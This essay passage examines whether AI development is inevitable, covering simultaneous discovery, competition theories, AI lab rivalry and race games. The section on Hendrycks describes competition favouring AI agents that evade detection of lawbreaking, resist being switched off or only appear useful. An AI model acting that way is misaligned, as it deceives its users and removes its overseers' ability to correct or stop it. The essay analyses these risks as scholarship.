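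The second observation is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs had irrigated fields, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so certain technologies and institutions must appear at certain stages.

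The aluminium case is impressive because the two men arrived at the same method as well as pursuing the same goal. The telephone is a less clear case because, as Painter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Antonio Meucci's "speaking telegraph" now complicates the story of Bell and Gray. Meucci's claim is several years older than theirs, so it adds an inventor but makes the invention less simultaneous.

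The essay's conclusion also allows for more human control than its title does. Timing is part of a technology's trajectory, so people have some control over that trajectory if they can hasten or delay an invention. Barnett and colleagues believe they can hasten automation, and they end by inviting software engineers to join them. Drago remarks that people who thought their cause was truly inevitable would not need to recruit. This is a little unfair, because someone can think a technology is inevitable and still want to benefit from being early. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Drago co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs, and argues for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

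### How many ideas nobody finds

A list of multiple discoveries leaves out the ideas that nobody had, and these matter most to the argument. A simple model of chance gives a way to estimate how many there are. Imagine that 1,000 researchers could each discover a certain idea, and that each has one chance in 1,000 of doing so. On average one of them will succeed, but by luck the number may be zero, one, two or more. If *m* is the average number of discoverers per idea, the probability that exactly *k* people find it follows the Poisson distribution:

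P(k) = m^k e^(−m) / k!

The results depend heavily on *m*:

| Average number of discoverers (m) | Found by nobody | Found once | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

With *m* at 1, more than a third of ideas go undiscovered. But a historian sees only the ideas that somebody found, and two or more people found about 42 per cent of those. Luck decided whether each idea was found, but a historian who saw so many multiples could easily conclude that discovery is inevitable.

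Nobody can count undiscovered ideas, so researchers infer *m* from the multiples. In this model there are *m*/3 triple discoveries for every double, so if *m* is 1, a list should contain one triple for every three doubles. In *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarises his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded in 1978 that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures". That implies a low *m*, because if *m* were 3, only one idea in twenty would go undiscovered. In 1979 he analysed 579 multiples and found that chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

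Determinists can reasonably reply that an idea nobody finds in one generation may still be available to the next. If each generation has a fresh chance with *m* at 1, only 5 per cent of ideas remain undiscovered after three generations. Most of Simonton's failures would then be delayed discoveries. But this assumes that each generation searches as hard as the last, which again depends on what people care about.

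More recent data also cast doubt on the model itself. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used a computer to search for multiples among 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020. They used an index that is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it builds on, a sign that the paper has displaced that work. Papers that displaced the same older work counted as versions of one breakthrough. A few breakthroughs had far more versions than a Poisson distribution would predict. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's and Simonton's data and in a database of protein structures.

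Li and colleagues reject Merton's mathematics but still conclude that he was right about inevitability. Their data do not support so strong a conclusion, because a collection of published breakthroughs leaves out any that were never made. They also define simultaneous discovery loosely. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's results, so the two papers were hardly independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes 64 of 80 papers it examined as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, and only 34 involved independent discoverers.

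If some ideas attract many more researchers than others, *m* varies and a long tail should appear. Suppose half of all ideas have an *m* of 1.9 and half have an *m* of 0.1. The average is still 1, but researchers miss 53 per cent of the ideas, compared with 37 per cent if every idea had an *m* of 1. They miss 15 per cent of the popular ideas and 90 per cent of the neglected ones.

The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers duplicate each other across whole fields, rather than in famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. Two or more teams worked independently on 2.9 per cent of protein structures between 1999 and 2017. For American patents, official disputes over who invented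 something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02 per cent.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate the chance that an idea would stay unpublished if somebody dropped it. If the chance that another person publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10 per cent, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy infers that the broad outline of knowledge is robust but its details are not. The most fragile ideas are those that unexpectedly turn out to be important, because few people are looking for them.

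That inference is better than either Merton's or Simonton's, though Clancy's 10 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement. It also supports the determinist view of AI in particular, because thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for more capable systems, and someone will soon try most of the ideas they expect to work.

### Societies that lost touch

Comparing groups that cannot read each other's work is a more direct test than using lists, because one group's discovery cannot keep another from making it too. If discoveries can follow only one path, separated groups should keep making the same ones.

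The First World War split European and American scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Clancy reports that economists compared the titles of papers and found that the two camps' research topics grew less similar with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans barely worked on. After the Cold War ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

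So scientists with similar training and knowledge did not all follow the same path. But differences in research topics are much smaller than differences between civilisations. Both sides in the Cold War built nuclear weapons, rockets and computers, with some help from spies. Clancy also finds it far from clear that the arrival of Soviet ideas transformed mathematics.

The Aztecs were separated from Europe for much longer, and the wheel is the most awkward part of the comparison. Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but used no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed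 carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull them.

Mesoamericans invented the wheel without any help from Eurasia, which supports convergence in discovery. But they didn't use it for transport, so the convergence did not extend to use. In 1519 the Spanish had steel weapons and ocean-going ships and the Aztecs had neither, so even if both were on the same path, they were at very different points along it after the same 10,000 years.

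A determinist can answer that the Aztecs would eventually have developed the missing invention. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any missing invention can be explained as not having arrived yet. He makes the same complaint about the essay's claim that nobody can forgo a technology that offers a decisive advantage, since a determinist can decide afterwards that any technology people did without was not decisive. To make the theory testable, determinists would have to state in advance which inventions should appear and how soon after their prerequisites, which Barnett and colleagues do not do.

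In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas criticises another common way of dismissing premodern societies that took unusual paths, which is to say that they were not truly technological civilisations. He argues that if a civilisation is by definition a society with monumental buildings, roads and an army, then the claim that all civilisations develop these things is circular. He gives the example of Cahokia, which became a complex and hierarchical society in North America without a writing system.

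Maas takes one version of the objection more seriously. In a later essay, Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts as an "economic force field", which made technical change more regular in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. On this view, we can learn little about our own society from the odd paths of earlier ones. Maas replies that premodern societies were never static, and that historians still disagree about whether industrialisation depended on coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement, so nobody knows which earlier paths could have led to it. He is right that premodern cases deserve some weight. But Heilbroner's revision makes determinism easier to believe by making it conditional. If markets make technical change regular, the order of invention depends partly on an economic system that people could in principle change.

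In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy partly agrees with determinists. He expects that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually, but that policy can greatly alter the timing, sequence and details of technology. Technology could have developed differently, he argues, because existing technologies can be combined in so many ways that inventors try only a small fraction of them, and because options that get an early lead tend to keep it. But the useful combinations may be few, and people can reach the same regularities in nature by many routes.

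Even an inevitable outcome can come about in very different ways. *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts the label "technodeterminist", compares the path to automation with the end of the British Empire. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its colonies sooner or later, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

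### One function, several forms

Even a fixed order of invention would not determine what form each invention takes. In a footnote, Heilbroner quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive, and argued that inventions would not arrive in such groups if they had no cause. That is reasonable, but people could still choose among the 21 means of flying.

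The best-known study of this kind, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), describes how different groups saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men admired it as fast and daring, while women and older men found it dangerous. Inventors offered air tyres to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists thought they did not need them. When bicycles with air tyres began to win races, the racers accepted the tyres as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker concluded that no design was simply the best, because each group had its own problem to solve.

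The bicycle is a weaker case against determinism than its fame suggests. The penny-farthing had a big front wheel because the pedals turned it directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. A chain and gears gave the same speed with small wheels and less risk of falling over the handlebars. The low bicycle has dominated almost everywhere for more than a century, as a determinist would expect.

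Automatic machine tools, whose history David Noble told in *Forces of Production* (1984), are a better case. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate metal cutting. In record-playback, a machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made the first part, then repeated them. In numerical control, staff away from the shop floor worked out the movements from drawings and fed them to the machine as numbers. Numerical control won, with heavy funding from the US Air Force. Noble argued that managers favoured it partly because it took control of the work away from machinists.

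Critics can reply that the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist could hardly cut by hand for a machine to record. That explains the choice better for aircraft than for ordinary parts, where record-playback could have worked. Both methods became possible at about the same time, and they gave the machinist very different roles. The insurance company's directors had a similar choice between agents that replace clerks and agents that assist them, regardless of how firms that choose the second later fare against competitors.

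### Convergence among AI models

One piece of evidence about timing in AI comes from Barnett and colleagues, who infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after that computing power became available, and released it in 2023.

The short gap is evidence that developers move quickly once they have the hardware. But it is a single case, chosen after the event, and computing power was not the only prerequisite. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He also notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. He cannot know that it was decades, but if the choices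 mattered at all, people influenced when the prerequisites arrived.

The small gap in ability between rival models looks like stronger evidence of convergence. The best models with freely downloadable weights come from China and are only some months behind the best closed models available to the public. Developers in rival countries, with different governments and access to chips, have built models with nearly the same abilities at nearly the same time.

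Yet these developers are not isolated from each other, as Hall and Héroult were. They read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and can study each other's products, and a developer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Because they can copy each other, a short lag between them is weak evidence that someone who had never heard of the transformer would have built anything like it. It is much better evidence that a leading developer cannot keep an advance to itself for long, and that one company stopping would not by itself keep the technology from spreading.

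## How competition can force the adoption of a technology

Competition from a rival can force a society to change in ways that a technology alone does not. Lynn White, the historian of the stirrup, wrote that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. The English had stirrups without becoming a feudal society, but this lasted only until the Normans, who fought on horseback, won at Hastings in 1066 and shared out English land among their own knights.

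Dafoe uses this kind of pressure to explain the broad patterns of technological history. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he accepted the remark about the door but added that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through". He argued that once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe developed the theory as an academic, but by the time of the interview he worked on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build advanced AI.

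### Military-economic adaptationism

In Dafoe's theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technology wins if three conditions are met. The competition must be intense and last long enough that groups with weaker arrangements eventually suffer for them. Technology must make new arrangements possible, meaning whole sociotechnical systems as well as devices. And some of these arrangements must give the groups that adopt them an advantage.

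A technology can spread through competition without making people better off. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread because farmers could feed more people on the same land than hunters could, even though the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell during the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

The theory also predicts where people have the most freedom. An island society can keep a custom that puts it at a disadvantage longer than a society on an open plain can. Any society can choose freely among arrangements that compete equally well, so the theory does not explain why some countries drive on the left. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed the environment above both kinds of competition, because a society that defeats all its rivals can still ruin the land it lives on.

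Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind large patterns in history. He compares a historian who notices such patterns to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. Colleagues who study how wind and thrown stones make waves might wrongly dismiss the idea because they know of no way for the Moon to move water, but they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

### Japan and the American steamships

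As evidence, Dafoe chose Japan, a society that had deliberately gone against what competition rewarded. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for about 250 years over a feudal order with samurai at the top. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and, Dafoe says, paid them not to make guns until people forgot how. Dafoe exaggerates, because villagers kept many matchlocks to scare animals off their crops. But Japan did let its weapons fall far behind Europe's, and this did the country no harm for two centuries.

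In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had made a real choice about technology, but one that could last only as long as the Western powers left them alone.

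The case fits the theory well, partly because Dafoe chose it to do so, and he admits that few others are as clear. The pressure on Japan came from the American government's decision to send warships. Nothing in the design of a steamship required that decision, and other people in Washington might have decided against it. Japan could no longer keep to its old course unless the Americans cooperated. Competition had therefore moved control of the trajectory from one society to the whole group of competitors, who could use it only by acting together.

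Dafoe's second example is less dramatic. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its taste for local government. They were expensive to run, and under the strain of war the cost became too high. (Dafoe's 2015 paper names the First World War and in the interview he named the Second. The earlier date fits better, since Parliament set up the board that built the national grid in 1926.)

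Two chosen examples cannot show that competition usually works like this. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a related idea on twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. They began with a model in which a government decides how strongly to support a new technology, a level they call *s*. Firms that depend on older technology lobby against it and consumers lobby for it, but all of them suffer if their country loses a dispute with another. The government then chooses the *s* that gives the highest value of

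3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

Here V is what each of the three parties can expect from international disputes. As *s* rises, the technology's value to firms, g_f, falls and its value to consumers, g_c, rises. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, is the probability of a dispute divided by a measure of how unequal countries are in power. When τ rises, each increase in *s* protects the country more, so the government supports the technology more strongly and the firms have less reason to resist it.

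The data fit the model. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption. This is better evidence than Dafoe's examples, but it is weaker than the 90,000-plus observations might suggest, because all the countries belonged to one international system that has gone through only a few long rises and falls in competition, and much else changed at the same times. The study also measures how fast countries adopt technology, mostly from abroad, and does not show that competition determines what people invent.

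### Free choices with a predictable result

Suppose ten of the hundred weaving workshops in a district install power looms. Every owner decides freely. One likes new machines, another promised her father to keep the hand-looms, and a third cannot get a loan. A historian could explain each decision from the owners' letters without mentioning any large force. But if the workshops with power looms grow faster, their share of the district's cloth rises whatever the owners' reasons were. After enough generations, nearly all the cloth comes from power looms, even if no owner ever changes her mind.

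A short calculation shows how fast this happens. Let *s* now stand for the adopters' share of total output, so that their odds are s/(1 − s). If adopters grow at a rate gA and abstainers at gB, each year multiplies those odds by (1 + gA)/(1 + gB). After *t* years:

s_t/(1 − s_t) = s_0/(1 − s_0) × [(1 + gA)/(1 + gB)]^t

Suppose adopters start with a 10 per cent share, so the ratio of their share to the abstainers' is 1 to 9, or 0.111. If adopters grow by 5 per cent a year and abstainers by 2 per cent, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.029 each year. After 50 years it has grown about 4.3 times, to 0.473, which gives adopters a 32 per cent share. If adopters instead grow by 30 per cent a year and abstainers still by 2 per cent, the yearly factor is 1.275. After 20 years the ratio has grown about 128 times, to 14.2, which gives adopters a 93 per cent share.

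| Years | Adopters' share, growth of 5% against 2% | Adopters' share, growth of 30% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 56% |
| 20 | 17% | 93% |
| 50 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 67% | over 99.9% |

Adopters need 76 years to reach half of total output at the lower rate and nine years at the higher rate. At the lower rate, an abstainer could work a whole career without feeling much pressure. No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent for long, and people disagree about whether AI could produce it.

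But abstainers can survive even as their share shrinks. In the faster case, their share falls from 90 to 7 per cent in twenty years, but their output rises by almost half. The Amish, who restrict their use of modern technology, have roughly doubled in number every twenty years, because they have large families and live in a country whose army protects them. Abstainers are in danger when adopters use their greater size against them, for example by outbidding them for land or sending warships.

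The calculation also assumes fixed growth rates, but people can change them. A law that limits every workshop's use of power looms removes much of the adopters' advantage, and the odds then move slowly or not at all. Such an agreement removes Dafoe's first condition for whatever it covers, though the workshops can still compete over patterns and prices. Agreement is easier among a few powerful parties than among many. Milner and Solstad point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology while they dominated the world. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which according to his theory should leave societies with more choice.

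### Vicarious selection

Most abstainers foresee that competition will shrink them, so they copy the adopters before it does. Dafoe explains this by vicarious selection, in which people try out the competition in advance and adopt the aims that it rewards. He takes the idea from a historian's work on aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another to see which ones crash.

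Companies do something similar when they compare their costs with an industry average, as do general staffs when they play war games. Stalin stated the reasoning openly in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under. When the threat is less pressing, people may keep pursuing the aim after they have forgotten the rival, as when managers come to value efficiency for its own sake. Bimber classed such norms as social practices and therefore excluded them from determinism proper. But if organisations without these norms tend to shrink, competition helps to explain why the norms are so common.

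The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so its government is very unlikely to be planning its cities for fear of a French invasion. Vicarious selection is an answer to this objection. Dafoe replied that claims about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence British politics, as they do politics almost everywhere.

The idea that managers can internalise competition makes Dafoe's theory harder to test. If a company automates because a rival is undercutting it, that counts as competition, and if it automates without a rival, that can count as internalised competition. Dafoe concedes that a critic could equally credit the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. One way to distinguish between these explanations is to look at cases where people misjudge the competition. When a board overestimates its rivals, it gives up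 options that real competition would have let it keep, and it does so because of its belief.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues argue that, under competition, AI able to do whole jobs must eventually beat AI that assists workers. They imagine improving room cleaning either by giving a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, or by building a robot that does everything by itself. Every room still needs a person if cleaners only get better equipment, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think this applies to virtually every job, and that any nation that refuses to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

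Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and a new tool cuts the time for a room from thirty minutes to six. The labour still costs $2 a room, and no tool can bring that to zero while someone has to be there. Once a robot can clean a room for less than $2 plus the cost of the tool, customers who care only about price will choose the robot. If cleaners accept lower wages, they only delay this.

This argument is convincing for cleaning, because few people mind whether a person or a machine cleaned the floor. It is less convincing where customers pay for human company or where the law requires a person to take responsibility. Governments can also forbid a cheaper method. Factory owners who employed children had lower costs than those who did not, until laws that bound all owners removed that advantage. Barnett and colleagues can answer that no such law binds rival nations, which is why so much of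 their case depends on competition between states.

Drago accepts that competition matters but thinks people can influence which kind of AI wins. His first reason is that very few researchers can advance the leading systems, so their choice of employer makes a difference. He says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another half a billion before the researcher accepted. His second reason is that harmful technologies create "countermarkets", in which people pay for a remedy. He argues that millions of workers will want tools that keep them employable, and that companies with so many customers get feedback quickly, so their products should improve faster. Solar panels became cheap in a similar way, as manufacturers made more of them.

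Drago wants companies to build AI systems trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person, and to build powerful AI for narrow fields such as biology. He admits he cannot guarantee success. He also thinks the opportunity is temporary, because workers who lose their wages can no longer buy the tools.

Neither of his reasons is secure. Researchers have bargaining power only while companies need them, and they will lose it if AI takes over AI research. Drago also relied on AI agents being poor in 2025, but agents have become far more capable since. He bases his case for countermarkets on the number of customers, but concedes in a footnote that this is not the same as purchasing power. In the insurance office, a clerk might buy an excellent assistant and settle twice as many claims, but the company would still compare her salary with the price of an agent. The comparison with solar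 power supports public policy more than consumer demand, since governments subsidised solar panels for years before the panels could compete. Drago's plan would have a better chance if governments subsidised assistive AI in the same way or taxed the alternative.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) made an earlier argument about how competition affects which AI systems spread, rather than which societies do. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because companies build many different agents, they base new ones on old ones, and customers copy or buy some much more than others.

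Hendrycks argues that competition would spread traits he calls selfish, meaning that they help a system to spread at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A company that tells its agent never to break the law may lose business to one that tells its agent not to get caught. An agent that is easy to switch off will disappear sooner than one that a firm has built into its daily operations. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. He thinks companies will also remove human checks as years pass without an error, because checking costs money.

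The three conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them establishes less than Hendrycks's argument needs. Selection also turned wolves into sheepdogs, because shepherds decided which animals bred. Which traits spread among AI systems depends on what buyers, developers and regulators reward, and many of them reward obedience. Dafoe makes this point about chatbots, which would be bad products if they didn't do broadly what users asked. He guesses that without any special effort on safety, the market might still have produced today's methods, about two years later.

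Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI became harder to understand as it improved. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they cannot inspect a modern neural network in the same way. He blames the competition to build impressive models. However, a monopolist would probably have switched to neural networks too, because they can do far more. Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed, and says coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop selection from operating.

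### What rivalry has changed in AI

The best-documented change in a safety decision came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them. The new version dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

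Anthropic weakened a safety promise and named rivalry as one reason. Companies tend to blame rivals for unpopular decisions, so there is reason to be cautious about this explanation. The second reason also matters, because effective regulation would have bound Anthropic's competitors too. The pledge had not caused Anthropic to fail in the market. The company acted on what it expected competitors to do, which makes this an example of vicarious selection, and nobody can say how much keeping the pledge would have hurt it.

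There is less evidence about research and releases. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), OpenAI began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows how quickly one laboratory can react to another. But the paper concludes that public records cannot show whether a disclosure by Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule. Its main concern is that a laboratory that publishes proof of a danger may also reveal how far its research has got, and that a rival may speed up in response.

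Experiments and models can isolate the incentive, though only in simplified settings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. The paper says direct evidence on the subject is still limited, and a player in an experiment risks much less than a company does.

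*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare competing laboratories with laboratories under a common rule. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy what all of them stand to gain, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Removing the contest for that prize closed more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between the two cases. When every laboratory published its findings immediately, so that none could get ahead, they slowed to the pace of the common rule. These results depend on the assumed payoffs, including a contest just strong enough to make laboratories spend half their computing power on research. They suggest that the prize for arriving first, more than indifference to danger, could drive most of the haste.

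Meta's bidding for a single researcher is a clear sign of rivalry, but much investment would happen even without rivalry, because companies expect AI to be profitable. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though the heads of rival companies have asked for one.

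Governments use the same reasoning. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes President Donald Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. This resembles the mechanism in Milner and Solstad's model, where a foreign threat weakens resistance at home. The warning shows that politicians use rivalry as an argument, but it doesn't show how much of its lead the United States would lose by adopting a particular rule.

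Competition can also favour safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes safety as a new part of the contest that China's AI industry is finding harder to neglect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that researchers have to establish the effects of competition case by case, because legal liability and the value of reliable products can encourage safer development. Much probably depends on who bears the risk. An insurer will soon stop paying for an agent that misreads its policies, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model whose developer spent another year testing whether it could help someone make a weapon.

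## How belief in inevitability affects what gets built

Governments and companies act on what they expect their rivals to do, so an expectation can change what they build even when it is wrong. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt's government later set up the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. As Technology and Society points out, Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

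The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen wrote in 2001 that although technology may not drive history, "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences". Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, similarly argued in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) that scholars could no longer simply dismiss determinism as crude, because it still shapes how the public thinks about technology.

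Wyatt calls determinism "justificatory" when people use it to defend a decision, as the insurance company's directors might. She calls it "normative" when a society has stopped holding anyone politically accountable for its technology. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, adds that justificatory determinism helps to produce the normative kind, because it discourages people from treating such decisions as political.

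### How a forecast can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton, who studied multiple discoveries, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and all try to withdraw their money. A forecast is self-fulfilling only if the event would not have happened without the belief, so a rumour about a bank that was going to fail that week anyway would not count.

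The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a well-known founder announces that machines will match human intelligence within ten years. Investors who believe him pay for data centres, and young researchers leave other fields to join his company or one like it. Rivals hurry to avoid coming second. Lawmakers see no point in limiting something they believe nobody can stop, or fear that limits would handicap their own country's companies. With more money, more talent and fewer rules, the systems improve faster than they otherwise would have, and people take the improvement as evidence that the founder was right.

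James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He adds that other approaches get too little support. For example, researchers who might have worked on AI that people can understand instead join laboratories that build ever larger language models, which leaves fewer alternatives.

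He argues from examples and does not measure any of these links. He cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Microsoft also put OpenAI's models into many of its own products, and a company can want better products without believing that human-level AI is inevitable.

Dotson gives a completed example from American farming, drawing on a historian's study of the word "agribusiness". In the middle of the twentieth century, powerful people used the word to present large industrial farms as the next stage of technical progress. Farm policy shifted towards subsidies for corporations. Schoolbooks later described the change as a simple advance in technology and left out the politics, which made similar policies easier to defend. Dotson calls this a vicious circle, though he counts the word as only one factor in the change. That caution is sensible, because tractors and combine harvesters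 lowered costs on big farms regardless of what people called those farms.

Belief can also attract money, talent and rivals without producing the technology. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and converse. Britain and the United States, afraid of falling behind, started large programmes of their own. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing such computers, and the rival programmes did not produce them either, because the methods of the time were not good enough.

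O'Sullivan notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-twentieth century. He thinks a date that keeps moving suits the industry because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to delay accountability. The same record is a problem for his theory, since decades of confident forecasts did not bring about what they predicted. The missed dates are also a weaker reason for doubt than they once were, because AI systems now do much of what the early forecasters described.

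### A game with two laboratories

Two AI laboratories must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hold back a risky system or race to finish it. If both hold back, each earns 4. If both race, each earns 2. A laboratory that races alone earns 3, and one that holds back alone earns nothing.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

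Let *p* be the probability that the other laboratory holds back. The average payoffs are

Holding back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back pays more only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means that *p* must be above 2/3.

Suppose each laboratory thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. Now suppose several famous people announce that a race is inevitable, and each laboratory lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, although neither the technology nor the prize has changed. Holding back now has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2 instead of 4. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the prediction was right.

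Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of whom can leave to catch a hare. Racing is inevitable here only if the laboratories expect it, and they could equally well settle on holding back.

Now suppose that racing alone has a payoff of 5. The average payoff from racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than 4p for every value of *p*. Even a laboratory that was certain of the other's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither had raced. The incentives alone make the race inevitable, regardless of what either laboratory believes about the other.

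Other cases fall between these two. If the payoff for racing alone is *T* and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is the better choice when *p* is above 2/(6 − *T*), as long as *T* is below 4.

| Payoff for racing alone (T) | How likely the other must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 67% |
| 3.5 | more than 80% |
| 3.9 | more than 95% |
| 5 | no probability is high enough |

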